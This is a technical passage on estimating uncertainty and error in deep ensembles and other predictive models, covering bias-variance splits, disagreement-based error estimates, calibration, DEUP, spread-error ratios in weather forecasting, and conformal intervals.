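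This definition of bias also differs from the one used so far because it compares the prediction with the observed label rather than the true probabilities. An ensemble that predicts 0.9 where the true probability is 0.9 has no reducible error, but its squared bias by this definition is at least 0.02. If the ensemble members differ only in their random seeds, the "bias" also includes the effect of the training sample.

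Chen and colleagues found that the squared bias was larger than the variance on misclassified inputs. So over all inputs, the squared bias was either roughly proportional to the variance or larger. A large spread is therefore a good warning of error, but when the spread is small, the error can be small or large. Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error of individual predictions when labels are unavailable. That would work for correct predictions, but without labels a user can't tell which predictions are correct.

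### Two proposed explanations

Chen and colleagues derive the alignment first from calibration. Take an ensemble whose members each put all their probability on one class, and consider the inputs for which 90% of the members choose class 0. The variance at each of these inputs is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of the inputs do have the label 0. Their squared bias is 0.02, and that of the remaining 10% is 1.62, so the average is

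$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1.62 = 0.18,$$

the same as the variance. If the members are less certain, the average squared bias exceeds the variance by an amount that depends on how uncertain they are.

The variance equals the squared bias on average over the whole group, including the misclassified inputs. In the example, the variance is nine times the squared bias on the correctly classified inputs and a ninth of it on the misclassified ones. Calibration therefore doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues found that the two match among correctly classified inputs alone.

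Chen and colleagues' other explanation uses *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. In the last layer, the representations of training examples from the same class cluster together, and the clusters move as far apart as possible. Chen and colleagues assume that a test input's representation equals its true class's representation plus random noise that differs between networks.

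This makes bias and variance rise together, as a simple case shows. A classifier's final step turns differences between its outputs into ratios between probabilities, so the same noise multiplies small probabilities by about the same factor. If the noise either halves or doubles the probability of the wrong class, an input where this probability would be 0.01 gets 0.005 or 0.02, and one where it would be 0.001 gets 0.0005 or 0.002. The average and standard deviation are both ten times smaller for the second input, so the variance stays proportional to the squared bias.

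Chen and colleagues derive a formula for two classes in which the relationship is looser. The squared bias is 0.85 times the variance when the class signal has strength 1, but only 0.07 times when the strength is 3.

The assumption also excludes the errors at issue here, in which all the networks reliably place an input in the same wrong class because of a shortcut or a mislabelled species. Under the assumption, every network's representation of an input lies near the true class, and only random noise moves it away.

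The alignment also depends on how error is measured. It largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues split the logarithmic loss into bias and variance. They prove that, for this loss, the ratio of bias to variance can take any value, even if the average prediction is perfectly calibrated.

### Disagreement as an estimate of the test error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks on the same data with different seeds and counted how often the networks chose different classes for unlabelled test images. This disagreement rate was close to a single network's error rate on those images. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets.

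The match is surprising, because two networks that are each wrong on 30% of the images could disagree on anything from 0 to 60% of them. The table shows averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
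| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also tracked small differences in test error between networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes. For networks trained on the same data with different seeds, the test error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

If each network predicts 1 for the class it chooses and 0 for the others, the expected disagreement rate equals the variance of these predictions. In this task, changing only the initial weights produced 88% of the variance produced by changing both the weights and the data, which is consistent with the large shares of variance that Jain and Bates found for the seed. Changing only the data produced all of it. Since either change alone produces almost all the variance, most of it appears to come from the interaction between initial weights and data.

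Jiang and colleagues prove that expected disagreement equals expected test error if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. Calibrated here means that, of the inputs that a share $q$ of the runs assign to a class, a share $q$ belong to that class. This must hold for every class and every $q$.

For two classes the proof is short. Take all inputs that a share $q$ of the runs assign to class 0. Two independent runs disagree about such an input with probability

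$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

By calibration, a share $q$ of these inputs has the label 0, and a run misclassifies each of them with probability $1-q$. The remaining share, $1-q$, has the label 1, and a run misclassifies each of those with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, the same as the expected disagreement. Since expected error and disagreement are equal for every value of $q$, they are equal over the whole test set.

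The equality again holds only on average. If $q = 0.9$, two runs disagree about each input in the group 18% of the time, but a run is wrong 10% of the time on inputs labeled 0 and 90% of the time on inputs labeled 1. Nakkiran and Bansal had already found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less. The theorem is also about averages over many runs, but in practice a single pair was enough, and Jiang and colleagues didn't fully explain why.

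### The calibration condition

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Researchers measure disagreement to estimate the error without labels, but checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and someone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the objection. They think calibration is a reasonable assumption when the test data resembles the training data.

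Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration carries over to other data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, even on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The estimate's assumption of calibration therefore holds least well on the inputs for which a user would most want to rely on it.

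However, Kirsch and Gal's results also give some support for using disagreement to predict error. Test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate on both datasets, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal call this an intriguing property of deep ensembles that the proposed calibration measures don't explain. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that disagreement approximately matched test error for many combinations of training and test data in a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Among pretrained networks, the match failed for those trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

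The theorem can't show that disagreement captures bias, because calibration rules out the bias that disagreement would miss. To see this, drop the calibration assumption. Let $r$ be the actual share of inputs with the label 0 in the group where a share $q$ of runs choose class 0. The expected error is now $r(1-q) + (1-r)q$, and subtracting the disagreement rate leaves

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q - r)(2q - 1).$$

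The factor $q - r$ is the average gap between the ensemble's prediction and the labels in the group. It contains the parts of the bias and the sample's effect that don't cancel across inputs. If $q = 0.9$ but only 70% of the inputs have the label 0, the disagreement rate is 18% and the error rate is 34%. If all runs choose class 0, the disagreement rate is zero and the error rate is $1 - r$, the share of inputs that all the runs get wrong. Assuming calibration makes the missing term zero, because calibration means that $q = r$ in every group.

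This term can be large. For D'Amour and colleagues' pretrained networks on ObjectNet, an estimate based on disagreement would have been about half the true error.

The disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty in particular. Kirsch and Gal show that its expected value is $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$, where $\bar p_k$ is the share of runs that choose class $k$. The same formula applies to the probabilities of any classifier, including a single network. If a label is equally likely to be either of two classes and half the runs choose each, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 50%, even though the ensemble's average prediction matches the true probabilities exactly. A close match between the disagreement rate and the test error can therefore come partly from label noise.

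### Whether the spread adds information

Disagreement might predict error only because networks tend to disagree on inputs where each network already has low confidence. In that case, a user could get most of the same warning from a single network's confidence.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this with a measure of uncertainty that splits neatly. For class probabilities $p$, let $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when the network is certain. The ensemble's uncertainty is then

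$$U(\bar p) = \text{variance between members} + \text{average of } U \text{ over members}.$$

If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is variance between them and 0.18 is their own uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the variance was higher on artificially corrupted images and images from other sources, such as CINIC-10, than on ordinary test images. But when they compared ordinary test images with these unfamiliar images at the same level of individual member uncertainty, the average variance was almost the same, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The variance rose on unfamiliar images because the individual members were less certain about them.

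Unlike the ensemble's spread, an ideal measure of missing knowledge should be higher outside the range of the training data, even where the noise is the same. Abe and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process trained on inputs between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0 than at equally noisy inputs within the training range. They therefore advise caution in using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

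This result is limited because the unfamiliar images all belonged to classes that the networks had trained on, and the test compared familiar with unfamiliar images, not right with wrong predictions. Members can also disagree even when each has low uncertainty. In the experiment with colored digits, the spread would have given a warning about the uncolored zeros that one network's confidence would not have given.

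Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single larger network of the same accuracy. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on the Brier score of one small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of test images. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both have more room to improve on images where the small network did badly. But the correlations were about as high between two equally accurate ensembles, or between two single networks, so the ensemble's gains were about as similar to the larger network's as to another ensemble's.

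By the ambiguity decomposition, the variance equals the ensemble's average improvement over its members. Abe and colleagues conclude that the variance estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction. Dern and colleagues later proved a version of this for random features.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used the entropy-based split to divide uncertainty into "aleatoric" and "epistemic" parts for twelve methods, including deep ensembles, and ranked the ImageNet test images by each part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

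Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and networks therefore learn less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the epistemic estimates with the disagreement between human annotators, which doesn't depend on the networks. They found correlations of at most 0.45, so they attribute the rest to how the formulas split the uncertainty. The estimate isn't exact, since human disagreement is only a rough measure of noise.

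The two parts aren't interchangeable, because a rank correlation of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. Some of that variation could be useful, but it brought little benefit in these tests. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each method distinguished wrong predictions from right ones, using the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a right one. Most methods, including deep ensembles, scored within 0.014 of a single ordinary network, even though each method could use whichever of fourteen summaries of its uncertainty worked best. For detecting corrupted images, the best summary often wasn't based on disagreement.

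Neither paper disputes that averaging several networks usually improves the prediction.

### Ranking inputs and stating the size of the error

Correlation with error is enough for some uses of the spread but not others. Suppose a hospital runs an ensemble on three groups of scans, with the following spread and expected squared error for each group. The last column adds the same shared error of 0.30 to every group, as a new scanner might.

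| Group | Spread | Squared error | Squared error with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the doctors have time to review only one group, they can use the spread to correctly choose C. This works with both scanners, because sorting the groups requires only that the error rise with the spread. Multiplying every spread by the same number, as in Young's linear model, would not change the order.

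With the old scanner, the error is five times the spread in every group, so a doctor with some labelled scans could find this factor and use it to estimate the size of the error. With the new scanner, the error is 35 times the spread in group A and 12.5 times in group C. The old factor would give an estimated error of 0.05 in group A, where the true error is now 0.35. The spread still ranks the groups correctly, but even the safest group now has a larger error than the riskiest group had with the old scanner.

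Ranking can fail too if the shared error affects some inputs more than others. If the new scanner distorted only the scans in group A, that group would have the smallest spread and the largest error. Shortcuts and consistent labelling mistakes can have this effect because they make the members agree on particular inputs.

Most of the favourable evidence concerns ranking. Chen and colleagues report correlations, Kirsch and Gal report a nearly linear rise, and Mucsányi and colleagues report the chance of ranking a wrong prediction above a right one. Jain and Bates report rank correlations between two measures of disagreement, so their evidence about error is less direct. Only the results of Jiang and colleagues concern the size of the error, but they give its average over a whole test set and depend on calibration.

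Users who only want to send the most doubtful tenth of cases to an expert can test the ranking once on labelled data and then sort by spread, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. They need to know the size of the error if they want to state an error bar or decide whether any case is safe enough to skip review. If the hospital had to review every group with an expected squared error above 0.08, the doctors should review groups B and C with the old scanner and all three groups with the new one, but they would review none if they took the spread to be the error.

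## Estimating the error that the spread misses

Errors that an ensemble's members share cancel when we compare the members with one another, but we can find them by comparing predictions with actual outcomes. To do this, we set some labelled examples aside before training and measure the ensemble's error on them. The squared error on this *held-out* data contains the noise, the squared bias and both variances. If we can estimate the noise and the variances, we can subtract them to get the squared bias.

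### Dividing up the held-out error

In the earlier worked example, a five-member ensemble had an expected squared error of 0.368. Suppose this is the average over a group of similar inputs and we don't know any of its parts. We could find them as follows.

1. Measure the squared error of the ensemble mean on the held-out examples, which is 0.368.
2. Subtract the noise variance, 0.25. This leaves the reducible error, 0.118.
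3. Divide the spread, 0.04, by the number of members and subtract the result, 0.008. This leaves 0.11.
4. Estimate the data-sampling variance by retraining on other datasets, and subtract that too. With an estimate of 0.02, the remaining 0.09 is the squared bias.

So bias makes up about three quarters of the reducible error.

Errors in each estimate carry over into the last number. For example, if the bootstrap understates the data-sampling variance, the estimate of the squared bias is too high. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of the first figure is 0.052 with 100 held-out examples and 0.016 with 1,000, so 100 examples are barely enough to distinguish a squared bias of 0.09 from zero. The subtraction also holds only on average over training sets, so it is best to average the held-out error over several retrained ensembles.

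### Where the noise level comes from

The second step requires a noise estimate that doesn't depend on the ensemble. If the noise variance were 0.34 and the bias zero, the held-out error would be 0.34 + 0.02 + 0.008 = 0.368, the same as before. No amount of held-out data with one outcome per input can distinguish these two cases without further assumptions. The ensemble's own variance output doesn't help, because it includes bias as well as noise.

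*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes three situations. In the first, the labels come from a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, so the noise is zero. In the second, we can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do when they repeat an assay. Half the squared difference between two measurements equals the noise variance on average. A thousand such pairs would estimate a noise variance of 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.011, again assuming Gaussian noise. The repetitions have to vary everything that counts as noise. For example, reading the same blood sample twice on one machine leaves out the variation between samples.

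In the third situation, we have no noise estimate, so the held-out error is only an upper limit on the reducible error. That limit can be enough for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere.

### Comparing the spread with the error

Weather forecasters have a routine check on their ensembles, which usually consist of many runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. If the ensemble is right, the actual weather behaves like one more member. With $K$ members of variance $v$, the squared error of the ensemble mean is then $v + v/K$ on average: $v$ from the weather and $v/K$ from the mean. The *spread-error ratio*,

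$$\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{K}} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the members}}{\text{root mean squared error of their mean}},$$

should therefore be 1. A ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is biased or its spread is too small, according to *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a paper on imitating physical simulations. It adds that a ratio of 1 is necessary for a perfect forecast but not sufficient.

Each member of a deep ensemble predicts the average outcome rather than a single possible outcome, so we have to subtract the noise from the squared error before computing the ratio. In the worked example, the ratio is $\sqrt{1.2 \times 0.04/0.118} = 0.64$.

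Ratios this low are common in recent machine-learning weather models, whose members differ in the random numbers used to generate the forecasts, not in their training seeds. The regional model *HRRRCast* (2025) has an average ratio of about 0.6. The ratio was about 0.43 in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), which used 16 members to forecast rain, so the members' variance was less than a fifth of the squared error. The global model *FourCastNet 3* (2025), however, has ratios near 1. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) found too little spread in both a learned model and a physics-based one, and attributes this partly to model error that neither ensemble accounts for.

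Multiplying the spread by a constant factor can correct it if the missing error is proportional to the spread. In the worked example, the factor would be 0.118/0.04 = 2.95. The hospital's new scanner instead added 0.30 to the squared error of every group of scans. A single factor fitted to those three groups would give squared errors of 0.18, 0.36 and 0.71, when the true values are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. A straight line with a slope of 5 and an intercept of 0.30 would recover them exactly. To choose between these corrections, we can sort the held-out cases by spread, divide them into bins and compare spread with error in each. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) does this with bins of 100 cases for a simplified model of the atmosphere.

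Enlarging the error bar may also be the wrong response. If the squared bias is 0.09 because every prediction is 0.3 too low, adding 0.3 to each prediction cuts the reducible error from 0.118 to 0.028. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) identifies a less obvious case, in which an ensemble's forecasts vary over the long run by a different amount than the weather does. Calibration can then require a smaller spread, even though the spread is already below the error.

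The check also applies only to the quantity we test. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) makes ensembles by randomly changing the weights of trained weather models. In ten-day forecasts for individual locations, four such ensembles had ratios between 0.94 and 1.11. For spatial averages, three of the four had ratios above 1.42, because each member was too high or too low by nearly the same amount everywhere.

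### Predicting the error with a second model

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), a method from Lahlou and colleagues, estimates the reducible error at each input. We record a trained predictor's loss on each held-out example and train a second model to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss gives what they call the *excess risk*. For squared error, this is exactly the reducible error. At an input like the one in the worked example, a perfect second model would predict a loss of 0.368, and the excess risk would be 0.118.

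Unlike the spread, this estimate includes bias, and it works for a single network. But it doesn't show how much of the excess risk is bias, so it can't replace the last two steps of the accounting. Its accuracy also depends on how well the second model generalises. That model has to learn from errors on data outside the original training set, because a model that learned from training errors would underestimate the errors on new data.

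The second model can also use the ensemble's spread and an estimate of how much training data lies nearby as inputs. It can then learn from errors on held-out data how large the error tends to be at a given spread.

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP on a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both methods distinguished the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.933. DEUP's error model had an advantage in this test because its training included errors on classes that the researchers had temporarily withheld from the main network. In a second test, on the effects of drug combinations, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP's estimates were of the right order of magnitude.

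An error model learns the average error under the conditions that produced its data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which applies DEUP to ranking company shares, calls it "regime-blind" for this reason. Suppose a predictor's squared error is 0.1 in calm markets and 0.5 in a crisis, and one held-out example in ten comes from a crisis. If the inputs don't indicate which kind of market it is, the best error model predicts 0.14 for both.

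### Modelling the gap itself

DEUP estimates the size of the error but not its direction. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, added a term for the signed gap between a simulator and reality. Leaving out a scale factor that they also included, the idea is to write each observation as

$$y = h(x) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $h$ is the model's output, $\delta$ is the *discrepancy* and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior, which assumes that the gap changes smoothly with the input. For a trained ensemble, we can keep its mean prediction fixed and fit $\delta$ to the held-out residuals. The result is an estimate of the bias at each input, mixed with whatever error came from the particular training sample and seeds.

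The method also uses smoothness to separate the gap from the noise, so it does not need repeated measurements. In the example of the straight line fitted to the parabola, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Near $x = 0.9$, the true curve is about 0.48 above the line. Ten held-out outcomes there would have an average residual of about 0.48, with a standard error of 0.03. Independent noise centred on zero would put all ten on the same side of the line only about once in 500 tries. The line's variance output included this gap as noise because it did not depend on whether neighbouring residuals agree.

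If the true gap changes abruptly, or if the noise is similar for neighbouring inputs, the method will not separate the gap from the noise correctly. Far from any held-out data, the Gaussian process becomes uncertain again, by an amount that depends on the prior. If we fit the model and the discrepancy together, the data can't determine how to divide the prediction between them. For example, a line at 0.33 with a discrepancy of $x^2 - 0.33$ fits as well as a line at zero with a discrepancy of $x^2$.

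### Parameters that fit each example in turn

Sometimes we need the error of a quantity calculated from many predictions. Materials scientists, for example, work out how much energy a defect in a crystal requires by comparing the energies of two similar arrangements of atoms. They predict these energies with fast models called *interatomic potentials*. If the model overestimates both energies by the same amount, the difference is correct, but error bars computed separately for each energy would make it look uncertain. It is better to repeat the whole calculation with several plausible sets of model parameters.

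A Bayesian posterior would provide such a range, but under misspecification it shrinks to a single setting as the data grows. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, show that if the labels have almost no noise, a good distribution over parameters must include, for every training example, some setting that fits that example exactly. Their method finds, for each example, the best overall fit among the settings that match it. For a model that is linear in its features $F(x)$, with least-squares solution $\theta^*$, the answer is

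$$\theta_i = \theta^* + \frac{r_i}{h_i}\,A\,F(x_i), \qquad h_i = F(x_i)^\top A\,F(x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on example $i$ and $A$ is the inverse of the average of $F(x)F(x)^\top$. The method then draws a box around all these settings and samples from it uniformly.

When a straight line is fitted to a noise-free parabola, the fit that has to match the curve at $x = 1$ is $0.5 + 0.5x$, and the fit that has to match it at $x = 0$ is the constant zero. The box contains intercepts from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. At $x = 1$, the sampled lines predict values from −0.5 to 1, which just includes the true value of 1. The range also includes the true curve everywhere else, whereas the spread over seeds was zero. But the range is a poor indicator of where the bias is, because at $x = 0.58$, where the least-squares line is exactly right, the range still runs from −0.29 to 0.79.

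In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) tested the method on tungsten. They trained a potential on 7,000 energies and about 123,000 force components from quantum-mechanical calculations, then sampled 500 settings of its parameters. On test data, the range of the 500 predictions did not contain the correct value for 2.1% of the energies and 3.3% of the forces. They also calculated properties that were not in the training data and compared the errors with the standard deviation of the 500 results.

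| Property of tungsten | Average error ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Energy of other crystal structures | 1.21 |
| Volume of other crystal structures | 0.52 |
| Stiffness under pressure | 0.89 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 0.99 |
| Energy of a surface | 0.24 |

For Gaussian errors, a correct standard deviation would give a ratio of about 0.8, so the estimates are roughly right for three of the properties and too large for volumes and surfaces. The range of predictions included all the reference values for every property in the table. Eleven of the twelve crystal energies were too low, so most of the error in them was systematic, and the method got its size roughly right.

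The method requires almost noise-free labels and far more training data than parameters. When a large neural network fits every training example exactly, every residual $r_i$ in the formula is zero. All the fits then coincide, and their range is zero. Swinburne and Perez developed the method for linear models, and it does not work for the usual deep ensemble.

### Intervals for the total error

*Conformal prediction* turns held-out errors into an interval for the next outcome. With 99 held-out examples, we sort the absolute errors of the ensemble mean and take the 90th smallest, $q$. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The interval from $q$ below the prediction to $q$ above it therefore contains the new outcome at least 90% of the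 time. No other assumption is needed, so the model can be biased and the noise can have any distribution.

In the worked example, if the errors are Gaussian with variance 0.368, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.0. The interval would be the same if the noise variance were 0.34 and there were no bias. Jiménez and colleagues therefore regard conformal prediction as a complement to estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not a replacement.

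The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. For the straight line and a noise-free parabola, with plenty of held-out data, $q$ is about 0.48. The resulting interval contains the true value for every input between −0.9 and 0.9, which covers 90% of inputs, and for none outside that range. A common variant divides each error by the spread before sorting, so that the interval is wider where members disagree, but this can't help where they agree on a wrong answer.

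### What held-out data can't reveal

All these methods learn about bias from labelled examples, so they can detect it only in the conditions that those examples cover. Suppose the training and held-out data for the parabola both have inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The best line is then the constant 0.083, and its squared bias averages 0.006 on the held-out data. At $x = 1$, the squared bias is 0.84, about 150 times as large.

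Held-out labels also have to be right. If they repeat a consistent mistake from the training labels, as with the mislabelled mushrooms, the mistake counts as truth in the accounting. The tungsten experiment has the same limit, because its reference values came from the same kind of quantum calculation as the training labels. It measured how well the potential reproduces that calculation, whose results may differ from the behaviour of real tungsten.

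### Choosing a remedy

Knowing the size of each part lets us choose the remedy that removes the most error. The last column of the table uses the figures from the worked example.

| Part of the error | Where the estimate comes from | Remedy | Most it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural variance | Spread divided by number of members | More seeds | 0.008 |
| Data-sampling variance | Retraining on other datasets | More data of the same kind | 0.020 |
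| Squared bias | What is left of the held-out error | A richer or less regularized model, better input features | 0.090 |
| Consistent label mistakes | Relabelling by independent experts | Better labels | Unknown |

Doubling the ensemble to ten members would reduce the error by only 0.004. Halving the bias would divide its square by four, which would reduce the error by about 0.068 if the variances stayed the same. They may not, so judging whether the change was worthwhile requires measuring the new model's held-out error.

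To choose between a richer model and a less regularized one, we can repeat the accounting with different amounts of training data. If the bias shrinks as the data grows, it is mostly estimation bias. If the problem is approximation error, the new model class should contain the old one. Kato and colleagues point out that even a larger class can be further from the truth than the old one unless it contains the old one.

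### Collecting data where members disagree

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, and many such algorithms pick the inputs with the most disagreement. Suppose that in region A the spread is 0.04 and the squared bias is zero, while in region B the spread is 0.01 and the squared bias is 0.30. Apart from data-sampling variance, the mean of five members has a reducible error of 0.008 in A and 0.302 in B, but an algorithm guided by the spread would choose A. If the spread in a region is inversely proportional to the number of labels there, A would need four times its current number of labels before the algorithm chose B.

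Lahlou and colleagues show the same problem with the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, which they use in place of the spread. They fitted the process to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, its standard deviation was far too small to cover the true function. After they added five more points, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, so it gave a learner no reason to explore the gap. DEUP, trained on the first model's errors, gave larger and more reasonable estimates in the gap.

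Lahlou and colleagues also used DEUP to search for the highest point of a noise-free function with ten inputs and many lower peaks. A search guided by the Gaussian process's own variance got stuck on lower peaks. When an error model first converted that variance into a predicted error, the search consistently reached the highest point, but they ran each method only three times.

Choosing which inputs to label by their estimated error instead of the spread can waste labels too. Without a noise estimate, the algorithm will keep requesting labels where the outcomes are noisy. Approximation error can cause the same problem. When the straight line is fitted to the parabola, the largest errors are at the ends of the range, so the algorithm would request more labels there. The line would move up to fit them and become less accurate in the middle, and no further labels could make it fit everywhere.
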